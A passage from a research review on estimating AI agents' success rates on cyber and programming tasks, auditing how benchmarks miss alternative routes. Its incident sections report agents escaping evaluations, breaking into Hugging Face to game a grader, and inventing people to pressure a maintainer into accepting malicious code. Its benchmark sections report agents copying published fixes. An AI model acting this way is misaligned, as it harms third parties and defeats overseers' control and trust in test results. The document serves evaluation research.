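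Some safety-relevant tasks are harder to divide into milestones. Phuong and colleagues struggled to do this for a self-spreading program that consults a language model, because the program's progress depends heavily on how that model behaves. They expect the method to become less useful as evaluations grow more complex, since a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

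### Estimates from expert help and reference solutions

When an agent fails a milestone in every run, Phuong and colleagues use a method called "expert best-of-N". At each step, the agent generates several possible messages, ranked by the probability that the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the run continues from there. If the expert picks the message ranked i, they multiply the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

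Højmark and colleagues tested this on the same ten tasks, with three assisted runs per task and a choice of 16 messages at each step. The average estimate was about 3%, while the agents succeeded in 58% of unaided runs under outcome grading. The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. The freon task, which the agent completed 91% of the time, received an estimate of 0.2%, while the program-modification task, which it completed 3% of the time, received 0.8%. The averages exclude assisted runs that failed, and that exclusion should have raised them.

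Most of this error comes from the weighting factor. If almost any message would make progress, the factor for that step should be close to 1, but the formula caps it at 1/2. On the doubling task, the estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2, while the true rate was about 96%. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate again without making the task noticeably harder. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one, so no formula can convert these scores into success rates. Importance sampling, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies to language models, is a principled way to set such weights.

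A correct weight would not solve the single-path problem. The expert decides which messages make progress and will tend to pass over a strategy they do not recognize. The assisted run then does not test that strategy, even if the agent would have succeeded with it.

The researchers also tried a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio, which shows this more clearly. The expert counts how many of ten messages make progress, uses that share as the success rate for the step, and continues from the best message. This removes the cap of 1/2, and the average estimate rose to about 41%. The estimates were still below the outcome success rate on eight of the ten tasks. With three runs per task, some of that gap may be noise, and starting each step from the best message can push the estimate up or down.

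The new method assumes that the messages the expert rejects never lead to success. If the expert approves three messages out of ten at each step, but a fourth would have worked equally well, the measured rate is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Over five steps, the estimate falls to about a quarter of the correct value. The researchers call the assumption questionable, especially as models get better at correcting their own mistakes.

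As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues' procedure calculates the probability that the model would write a reference solution exactly, by multiplying the probability of each token given everything before it. This requires no successful runs, but it counts only one of the sequences that reach the goal and leaves out even slight rewordings of the same plan. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the product is about one in 1.4 billion, although the model may solve the task routinely. The result is a valid lower bound on the success rate, but an argument that the model can't do the task needs an upper bound.

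### What short tasks from 2024 can show

The experiment shows that the single-path assumption can fail badly even on short tasks chosen to be sequential. It provides much less evidence about how large the error is on dangerous tasks. Under outcome grading, the agents completed nine of the ten tasks at least 25% of the time. Only the program-modification task had a success rate close to the low rates that matter for an inability argument, and its three successes are too few to estimate f usefully.

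The ten tasks may also understate or overstate how often agents succeed without following the intended route. All the agents had instructions to submit the milestones, which probably kept them closer to that route than an unaided agent. But most of the tasks ended in a short answer that an agent could sometimes guess, and many dangerous tasks do not end in such an answer.

Testing the method at lower success rates would be expensive. At one success in 1,000 runs, observing even ten successes would cost around $100,000 at AISI's average price. A new experiment would also need harder tasks, because newer models would complete most of the 2024 tasks too reliably for a repeat to be informative.

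### Later comparisons

No direct replication with newer models appears to have been published. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare some form of step-by-step scoring with overall success, but none was designed to test the milestone method.

Researchers who build agents for phones and websites often score them against one recorded sequence of actions. For *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. Scoring against the single recorded path understated agents' success by up to 16 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms. Scores that accepted the alternatives agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes an agent whose success rate was 12% against recorded paths and 36% on live websites. A recorded path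 fixes every action, so a list of a few milestones would probably produce smaller gaps.

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. It tested seven models on 57 tasks in which an agent writes code to reconstruct an image from raw scientific measurements. In one test, the model wrote a plan, which experts compared with a reference plan. In another, it received the reference plan, much like a prepared state, and wrote the individual functions. In the full runs, it did everything from the start and was scored only on the quality of the final image.

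Claude-4.6-Opus passed the planning test on 29 tasks and the function test on 13. Multiplying the two pass rates gives 11.6%, but the model succeeded on 17 tasks (29.8%) in the full runs. It had passed both separate tests on only five of those 17. For all seven models, the product was lower than the full-run success rate, by factors of 1.25 to 18. The two models with the smallest products had the largest factors.

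Multiplying average pass rates across tasks can itself produce an underestimate if a model passes both tests on the same easy tasks and fails both on the rest. This explains little of the gap for Claude-4.6-Opus, which passed both tests on seven tasks (12.3%), close to the 11.6% expected if the results were unrelated. It failed two of those seven in the full runs, which usually means that the separate parts did not fit together. Including fitting the parts together as a third stage would lower the product to about 8%.

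Not all of the other 12 successes took a different route. The function tests were separate from the full runs, so a model could fail a test and still get the same function right in the full run, where it could use error messages and poor images to find what to fix. The function tests were also strict. In 42% of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the code was consistent but used a different sign, scale or other convention from the reference. On a medical scanning task, the model failed the tests for two parts of the program, then corrected itself over five rounds and produced a good image with a different algorithm. On a task about a moving black hole, it ignored the motion model in the reference plan and treated the image as nearly still. The result passed because the motion in the test data was slow.

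*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both checkpoints and final success in the same runs of simulated hacking tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a generated value and use it again later. After seeing the value, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 205 of 210 runs (98%), but the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 90 of 249 (36%). Both models had to pass the checkpoint to succeed, yet their success rates after it differed greatly, so a stage rate measured on one model poorly predicts the rate for the next.

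With a hint about which services to contact, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95% of runs, up from 66% with an uninformative message of the same length. The same hint lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate from 99% to 79%. Stage prompts could likewise raise or lower measured pass rates.

In another task, the agent's preferred method gave an unclear result. Shao and colleagues set a checkpoint to study what the agent would do if it tried the method again and got a second unclear result. None of the 20 runs reached this checkpoint, because the agents generally switched to another method after the first unclear result, but 18 runs completed the task. If an evaluator had used the checkpoint as a milestone, the measured pass rate would have been zero, even though the agents completed the task 90% of the time.

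## Benchmark audits of how agents reached the goal

Measuring f, the share of successes that follow the chain, requires examining complete successful runs to see which route each one took. Large benchmarks provide plenty of runs, but most record only whether the agent reached the goal. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups also checked how agents reached it on hacking and programming tasks. None of the groups set out to test the milestone method, and each defined the intended route differently, so their figures measure slightly different things.

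### A supplied flaw and a secret flag

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested agents on 898 tasks, each built around a real software flaw that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program, and the agent has to develop it into a working exploit, which makes the target run code the attacker has no right to run.

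Each target holds a newly generated secret string, the flag, which the agent can read only by achieving this unauthorized code execution. Capturing the flag therefore shows that the agent reached the goal, whatever its route. An AI judge then reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the supplied flaw. The benchmark's main results count a run as a success only if it passes both tests. The count of captured flags and the count of successes resemble the two grading rules that Højmark and colleagues applied, except that here the chain has a single milestone, the use of the supplied flaw.

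Seven models made one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and with standard defenses turned off.

| Model | Flags captured | Flags captured through the supplied flaw | Share through the supplied flaw (f) | All flags divided by intended-route flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% | 1.20 |
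| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% | 1.50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | 1.29 |

(The paper prints 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%.)

Together, the models captured 575 flags, 369 of them (64%) through the supplied flaw. The most extreme ratio, 2.75 for GLM-5.1, is based on only 11 flags, and a 95% confidence interval for that model's f runs from about 15% to 65%. The difference in f between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 captured 2.2 times as many flags as GPT-5.4 through the supplied flaw, but about eight times as many by other means (90, up from 11). An evaluator who applied GPT-5.4's f to GPT-5.5 would have expected about 24 flags captured by other means.

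Wang and colleagues read some of the runs in which the agent had used a different flaw and found two patterns. In the more common one, the agent came across a nearby, more powerful flaw while studying the one it had been given, and switched to it. In the other, the agent concluded that the supplied flaw was unusable under the test conditions and searched for another, sometimes by reading the source code and in a few cases by feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs.

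Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also often ended the run early because they judged the supplied flaw unusable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and captured two flags by other means, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and captured 21 that way. What an agent does after giving up on the intended route therefore has a large effect on f, but a staged test that ends when the agent fails a milestone does not measure this behavior.

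In many tasks, the agents may have been right to give up on the intended flaw. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which analyzes a July 2026 incident during ExploitGym runs, cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through that flaw. On those tasks, an accurate estimate of the chance of success by the intended route would be zero, but an agent might still capture the flag by another route.

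*CyberBinGym* (2026), a later benchmark, reuses some of ExploitGym's software and gives agents compiled programs from before and after a fix, without the source code. In one shared case, the documented flaw was a failed memory allocation, but ExploitGym's judge had found that the successful exploit did not use it. In another, a CyberBinGym agent pursued one crash without success, while an ExploitGym agent had exploited a different bug.

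### How far to trust the judge

The shares in the table depend on the judge's verdicts. To check those verdicts, two of the ExploitGym researchers independently labeled 59 successful runs, dropped one that neither could decide, and compared their labels for the other 58 with the verdicts of two AI judges. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 human labels. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly classified the other two runs as using the supplied flaw.

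For five of the seven models, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 out of 313, and people settled the rest. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it made its one kind of error at the same rate on those runs (two in 28), about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used some other flaw, and the model's f would be 67% instead of 69.5%. The correction is small, so judge errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two counts.

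The judge's definition of the intended route is also loose, since it requires only that the exploit use the supplied flaw. Two exploits that use it may have nothing else in common. An evaluator who added milestones for the later steps would probably exclude more of the successes and get a lower f.

### What several agents solve between them

The best single agent, Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks by exploiting the supplied flaw within two hours. Across all the experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, 239 tasks were solved by at least one agent. The overlaps that Wang and colleagues report imply that this total would be about 190 with a two-hour limit.

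They suggest that the models rely on different strategies, but chance probably explains part of the increase. Each model tried each task once, and a second attempt by the same model would also have added some successes. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at finding and exploiting 110 known flaws in web applications. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16.1% of the flaws in an average attempt, but on 28.2% in at least one of the three.

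Whatever the cause, an attacker with access to several models can benefit from it by giving the same task to each model in turn. A developer's estimate for a single model does not account for this.

### Flags without a demonstrated attack

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designer hides a secret string in a program, website or file, and the solver must recover it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 such exercises from four benchmarks, including Cybench.

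Their method, CTF-ABACUS, turns the record of each run into an ordered list of commands and results. An AI judge assigns each step to one of five phases of an attack, from preparation to actions after the break-in. The method then finds the first step that genuinely exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the exploit comes before the flag and the flag comes from the target, the run counts as a demonstrated exploit. People reviewed the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

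The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Milner and colleagues found a demonstrated exploit behind 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the agent correctly derived the flag in its reasoning without running an attack. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The share with demonstrated exploits ranged from 62% to 87% across benchmarks.

Runs without a demonstrated exploit reached a typical depth of 2.8 on the five-phase scale, compared with 4.3 for the others. They also reached the exploitation phase less often (42% compared with 89%). The comparison is partly circular, because Milner and colleagues use the presence of an exploit to sort the runs. Security researchers who judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the method's verdicts agreed with it on 93.5% of the demonstrated exploits and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones.

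The 72.9% figure is not a measure of f, because "not demonstrated" does not always mean "by another route". An agent that derives a flag in its reasoning may be doing the calculation the designer had in mind without writing a program for it. On one exercise, all six models derived the flag in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues had the same problem when models gave the output of a long program without having run it.

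The unsupported recoveries are also a mixture. In 151 of them, the flag was exposed somewhere in the environment and the agent read it. Many of these are probably alternative routes, although on a very easy exercise, reading the right file may be the whole task. In 17 others, the agent remembered the flag or looked it up. In one of these runs, the agent could not reach the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag. This worked only because somebody had already published the secret, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a target whose secret is new.

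The true f could be higher or lower than 72.9%, partly because Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions. A demonstrated exploit may therefore be quite different from the one the designer planned.

The comparison of models on the same exercise doesn't require knowing the designer's plan. On 196 exercises, at least one model recovered the flag. Every recovery came from a demonstrated exploit on 46% of these, and none did on 13%. On the other 40%, some models demonstrated an exploit and others did not. All six models read an exposed flag in only five exercises. The share of successes with a demonstrated exploit therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, so an evaluator can't determine it by inspecting the task alone.

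Auditing runs this way takes effort, and Milner and colleagues found no easier substitute. They tried classifying each run by keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. The method picked out 28% of the demonstrated exploits and 29% of the unsupported recoveries, no better than guessing. The same command can be careful analysis or a lucky look at an exposed file, depending on what came before it.

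### Flaws that nobody described

Some benchmarks use a scoring rule that automatically discards alternative routes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. For each flaw, the agent had to write an input that triggered it, but did not have to develop that input into an attack. The researchers ran each input on the program before and after the developers' fix, and counted it as a success if it crashed only the unfixed version.

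Agents also produced 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed the fixed version. Most of these inputs must have triggered something other than the described flaw, since the fix should have removed it. Of these inputs, 35 still crashed the latest versions of the programs, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unreported flaws (the paper's introduction says ten) that the agents had not been asked to look for. The nine had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

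In 18 other cases, the fix was incomplete and the agent had triggered the original flaw, so a crash in the fixed version does not prove that the agent took another route. Wang, Shi and colleagues don't report how many crashing inputs the agents produced in total, so f cannot be calculated from these results. The results do show how a benchmark can record a failure when the agent has found a real flaw.

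Unlike asking an AI judge, running a solution on a version of the task with the intended route closed shows directly whether the solution depends on that route. Such a version is easy to make for a software flaw with a published fix, but much harder to make for most other tasks.

AgentCyberRange has a similar rule. Its automatic checker confirms that an attack on a web application had a real effect, then gives credit only if the attack used one of the web addresses on the benchmark's list. Agents also found valid flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images. Liu, Dai and colleagues do not say how many of these unlisted flaws agents found, but they acknowledge that their scoring may undercount "alternative valid attack paths".

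### Programming tasks with a published answer

In many programming benchmarks, an agent must fix a problem that the software's developers have already fixed. The intended route is to read the code, find the cause and write a fix. An agent with internet access can instead download the developers' fix.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents tried to obtain or reproduce an existing solution. They ran three open-weight (downloadable) models three times on each of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 113 tasks from DeepSWE. Three AI judges read every run and voted on whether the agent had tried such a shortcut and whether it had helped. Shortcuts included downloading newer code, searching the project's local history for later changes, and reproducing the developers' fix from memory.

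The researchers also repeated the experiment with an added instruction that told agents to work independently and warned that any solution based on outside help would be discarded. The table gives the results with internet access. The fourth column, which corresponds to f, is the share of solved runs in which the judges found no successful shortcut.

| Model and benchmark | Solved | Solved with a shortcut | Share of solved runs without a shortcut | Solved when told to work independently |
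|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Multilingual | 80.6% | 35.7% | 56% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.7% | 63.9% | 27% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, SWE-bench Multilingual | 89.6% | 72.1% | 20% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSWE | 44.5% | 7.7% | 83% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSWE | 65.5% | 3.2% | 95% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSWE | 62.2% | 3.8% | 94% | 59.9% |

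The two benchmarks differ mainly in how often a shortcut was available. On DeepSWE, agents tried to get newer code from the internet in 44% to 75% of runs, but this helped in only 6% to 11%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they tried in 30% to 68% of runs, and it helped in 28% to 64%. DeepSWE's creators describe its tasks as original, which would explain why there was less to download. Agents behaved similarly on both benchmarks, but the values of f were very different, as in the earlier example of two company networks where only one had a copy of the file in its backups.

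DeepSWE was also the harder benchmark. In the simple models described earlier, f falls as the steps of the intended route get harder, but only if a shortcut exists and stays equally easy to notice. DeepSWE's tasks had fewer usable shortcuts and a higher f, so an evaluator cannot infer f from difficulty alone.

Some agents turned to another shortcut when one was closed off. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off internet access on SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted shortcuts just as often, in 91% of runs, and shortcuts based on memory helped in 34% of its runs, up from 21%. That increase is less certain than the figures in the table, because people who checked whether a shortcut had helped this model agreed with the judges in 93% of sampled runs with internet access but only 70% without it.

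### An orderly run that matches no reference

An audit can also compare a successful run with other successful runs of the same task. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENTLENS* for 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 programming tasks. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a branching map of working solutions. They then compared each run with a map built from other runs, checking how much the two overlapped and whether the agent explored, made changes and tested them in a sensible order.

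About 53% of the successful runs were orderly but overlapped little with the map. Even though the map combines several working solutions, it therefore left out much of what other successful agents did, and a single expert's solution would presumably leave out more. However, the overlap is measured on individual actions, such as opening a particular file, so two runs that hardly overlap could still both pass a broad milestone such as "has found the faulty function".

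Sahoo and colleagues found that 10.7% of the successes were "lucky passes", runs that passed the tests after a poor process, such as repeating similar edits until one worked. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Few lucky passes are evidence of alternative routes, since they put only 15 of the 122, or 1.3% of all successes, in a category for different but valid approaches.

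Another 41 were partial repairs that passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the problem. Counting such runs as off-chain successes would overestimate the agent's ability, so auditors need to confirm that an agent fully reached the goal before asking how it did so.

### From a share of successes to the error of an estimate

In ExploitGym, f was 57% for GPT-5.5, so the model succeeded 1.75 times as often overall as it did through the intended route. A milestone estimate may be too low by less than that factor, because some agents that took another route could have completed the intended one, and a staged test that steers them onto it will count that ability.

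In the programming audit, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, and only a fifth of those solutions involved no shortcut. When the researchers told the agent to work independently, it still solved 76.9%, so it had mostly taken shortcuts because they were convenient. An evaluator who had tested only the intended route in this way would have underestimated the agent's success rate by a factor of about 1.2, or 1.3 after removing the few solutions that still relied on a shortcut. The original runs alone would suggest a factor of about five, because they don't show how often the agent could have succeeded without the shortcuts it took.

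In the notation introduced earlier, 1/f is the true success rate, wc + q, divided by wc. A steered test measures c, the success rate on the intended route. Missed routes can therefore make the test result too low by at most a factor of 1/f, as long as steering doesn't make the agent worse at the intended route.

The agent's reason for leaving the intended route determines which end of this range applies. In ExploitGym, the agent more often switched to a better flaw that it happened to notice, and might well have succeeded with the one supplied. Less often, it had judged the supplied flaw unusable. If that judgment was correct, c is zero for that task, and the staged test would miss the agent's ability completely. Wang and colleagues do not report how many runs followed each pattern.

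None of these audits measured f on tasks that an agent almost never completes. Some overall success rates are low, such as GLM-5.1's 1.2% (11 flags in 898 tasks), but that figure is an average over many different tasks, with one attempt at each. The model may be able to do a few of them fairly reliably and hundreds not at all, so its f of 36% probably describes the easier tasks.

ExploitGym reran the tasks that each agent had solved through the supplied flaw, this time with standard defenses turned on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Tasks solved in other ways were not rerun, so the results do not show whether the alternative routes survived the defenses better or worse than the intended one. That comparison would have given some indication of how f changes when a task becomes harder.

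Measuring f is hard where success is rare, because only successful runs provide information about it. If an evaluator observed ten successes and all ten followed the chain, f would be at least 74% with 95% confidence, and the true success rate would be at most 1.35 times the chain term. But an evaluator with ten successes can estimate the success rate by counting them. One who has seen no successes, and therefore needs the milestone method most, would have to use a value of f measured on easier tasks or other agents.

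## Incidents outside the intended route, and which unplanned successes count

When successes are too rare to measure f, evaluators can still find unlisted routes in runs that went wrong. In July 2026, agents in two cyber evaluations went outside the assigned exercise and acted against real organizations. Investigators have published detailed accounts of both incidents.

### OpenAI's ExploitGym runs

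On July 8, OpenAI began ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents, based on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, on the flaw in its own task. Instead, some reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared service meant for installing software, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

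OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the solutions to their exercises. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that later investigations revised this account. Within hours of contacting each other, the agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. But they knew from the ExploitGym paper that a judge might reject a flag captured without using the supplied flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could make a calculated flag look legitimately captured. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on the check for how flags were captured, and the calculated flags would have passed.

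The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that could not be solved through the supplied flaw. ExploitGym's developers had not included such tasks on purpose, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. In a similar case that OpenAI describes from a training run in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to break through the network restrictions.

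### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute ran seven models on two such networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

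In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Lu and Bengio explain that the project's name resembled the simulated target's, and the agent inferred that compromising the project would help it reach the target.

AISI gives several explanations. The agents were persistent, and nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. In other runs, the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution, so the prompt cannot explain every case.

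The earlier examples kept the off-chain probability q fixed while the intended route became harder. If agents search more widely when the intended route is closed, or looks closed, then q rises as c falls, and the milestone estimate for a hard task is even less accurate. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more "creative" solutions, but neither incident included a matched set of easier tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

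### What an incident says about a route

A single run can reveal a route that no designer listed. An expert writing milestones for AISI's exercise would probably not have included "has persuaded a stranger to accept a code change". The run also shows that an agent can think of the route without a hint.

It is much weaker evidence of how often agents will take that route elsewhere. In AISI's test, agents took out-of-scope actions in 21% of runs with Mythos 5, 3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

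A much larger search found a much lower rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude models might have had internet access by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, and a broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Even so, one run in 12 and one incident in tens of thousands of transcripts are too far apart for either to serve as a general rate.

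AISI later tested the behavior more systematically. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope party in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in at most 1%. Some of these rates may not hold outside the simulation, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, and the newer Claude models, which had the lowest rates among Anthropic's models, often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

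The simulations measured only how often the models took the route. An AI model stood in for the internet, so its responses can't show how often a real maintainer would accept the code.

The incidents provide little evidence about whether the routes work. AISI reports that the attempts were unsuccessful, though some actions had limited effects. Even ten failures in ten independent attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. AISI saw fewer separate attempts than that, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The open-source project had no connection to the simulated network, so the agent probably would not have obtained the data even if the maintainer had accepted the code.

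The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in did not get them a passing score. According to OpenAI, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack produced little of use for deceiving the grader, and activity fell off sharply after a day or so.

### Counting for a skill and counting for an outcome

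Researchers disagree about whether to count successes outside the intended route. Milner and colleagues, who built CTF-ABACUS, argue that a score overstates an agent's skill if it includes flags obtained without a demonstrated exploit. When they counted only demonstrated exploits, the scores of all six models fell by 17% to 23%, and the models' ranking changed.

In ExploitGym's main results, Wang and colleagues count only exploits that use the supplied flaw, because real software often has several flaws, many easier to exploit than the supplied one, and an agent may already know about flaws in old versions. Focusing on one flaw also lets them compare agents under controlled conditions and helps defenders judge how serious that flaw is. Yet they call the agents' use of other flaws "an important capability signal in its own right".

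Højmark and colleagues, in their criticism of the milestone method, count any correct final answer as a success, whatever the route.

Most of this disagreement disappears once each side states its claim. If the claim is that an agent can turn a given flaw into a working exploit, a flag that the agent read from an exposed file or captured through some other flaw is no evidence for it. Evidence for a particular skill must therefore come from successes by the intended route, or at least by a route that uses the same skill.

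An inability argument is about an outcome, and one working route defeats it, so the evaluator has to count every route open in the setting the claim is about. For such an argument, Wang and colleagues' first reason supports the opposite conclusion, because if real software often has an easier flaw than the supplied one, an attacker can use that flaw too.

Forbidden routes count because a route can still work when a rule prohibits it. Lu and Bengio give an everyday example, reported by ABC News in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, tested this on the person at the front of the queue, and moved its user to third. He had not asked it to remove anyone, and when he told it to undo the change, it could not. The agent broke an obvious social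 rule, but a claim that it couldn't move him up the list would have been wrong.

The evaluator also has to specify that world's software, defenses, internet access, and number of agents. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents in the OpenAI incident achieved things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents' success refutes a claim that hundreds of cooperating agents cannot do something, but not necessarily the same claim about one agent working in isolation.

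An agent may also decline a route it could have completed. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models had stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 and several other models had mostly reasoned that it was out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly met or expected practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. Only the practical barriers are evidence of inability, and a more capable model might overcome them. If a capability claim has to hold for a user who persuades or retrains the model to cooperate, the evaluator should treat a refusal as a route not yet tested. Refusals do support a different claim about what the model will do of its own accord.

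Benchmark designers cannot know which of these claims readers will base on a score, so it helps to publish both counts, as ExploitGym does.

### Four kinds of unplanned success

Evaluators can sort unplanned successes by asking whether the route would exist outside the test. A route that depends on something that exists only in the test, such as a misplaced answer file, is a test artefact.

| Unplanned success | Claim that the agent has the skill | Claim that the agent cannot reach the outcome |
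|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer in the test files | Does not count | Counts only if real targets expose secrets in the same way |
| Memorized public solution | Does not count | Counts only if the solution would also work on real targets |
| Different real flaw in the target | Counts for exploitation in general, not for the supplied flaw | Counts if systems covered by the claim have the flaw |
| Attack on a third party | Does not count for the set exercise | Counts if it works, even if it is forbidden |

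A leaked answer is usually an artefact of the test. So is a flag that an agent calculates from the benchmark's own formula, as the OpenAI agents did, because no real company protects its files with that formula. But organizations do leave passwords and other secrets where outsiders can read them. The same agents got into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials that its users had exposed on the public internet. If an agent read an exposed secret, the evaluator should therefore check whether the exposure was a mistake in building the test or a realistic feature of the target.

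When an agent uses a memorized solution, it matters whether it memorized the flag or the method. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, wrote that the exercise was "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway. Only the method may be useful elsewhere, because attackers routinely use published techniques on systems whose owners have not installed the fix. ExploitGym's judge rejects exploits copied from public sources. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but an argument that a model cannot carry out an attack would then overlook a real route.

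Exploiting a different flaw in the target requires much the same skills as exploiting the supplied one, and sometimes more, since the agent has to find the flaw first. Whether such a success counts against a claim of inability depends on which systems the claim covers. Benchmarks often use old versions of software with some defenses turned off. If developers have since fixed the flaw, the route no longer works on updated systems but may still work on others.

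Attacks on third parties are the hardest case to count. AISI's agents attempted one and failed, so the incident adds a route to the evaluator's list but no success to the total. The test may understate how well this route works, because test artefacts can remove routes as well as add them. A real company installs software from many outside suppliers, and an attacker may get in by compromising one of them, whereas the simulated network had no link to the project that the agent attacked.

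### Closing the hole and running the test again

If an evaluator finds an unplanned route, closes it and repeats the test, the new success rate measures how often the agent succeeds when that route is unavailable, which is not what the original test measured.

In the file example, suppose the agent gets the protected file in 12% of runs, including 8% in which it finds the copy in the backups. If the evaluator deletes the copy and reruns the test, the success rate might fall to 6% rather than 4%, because in some runs where the agent would have found the copy, it now logs in instead. For networks without such a copy, 6% is the right figure. If a quarter of real networks keep one, the rate across all networks is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 6% = 7.5%, and an inability argument based on 6% would be too optimistic.

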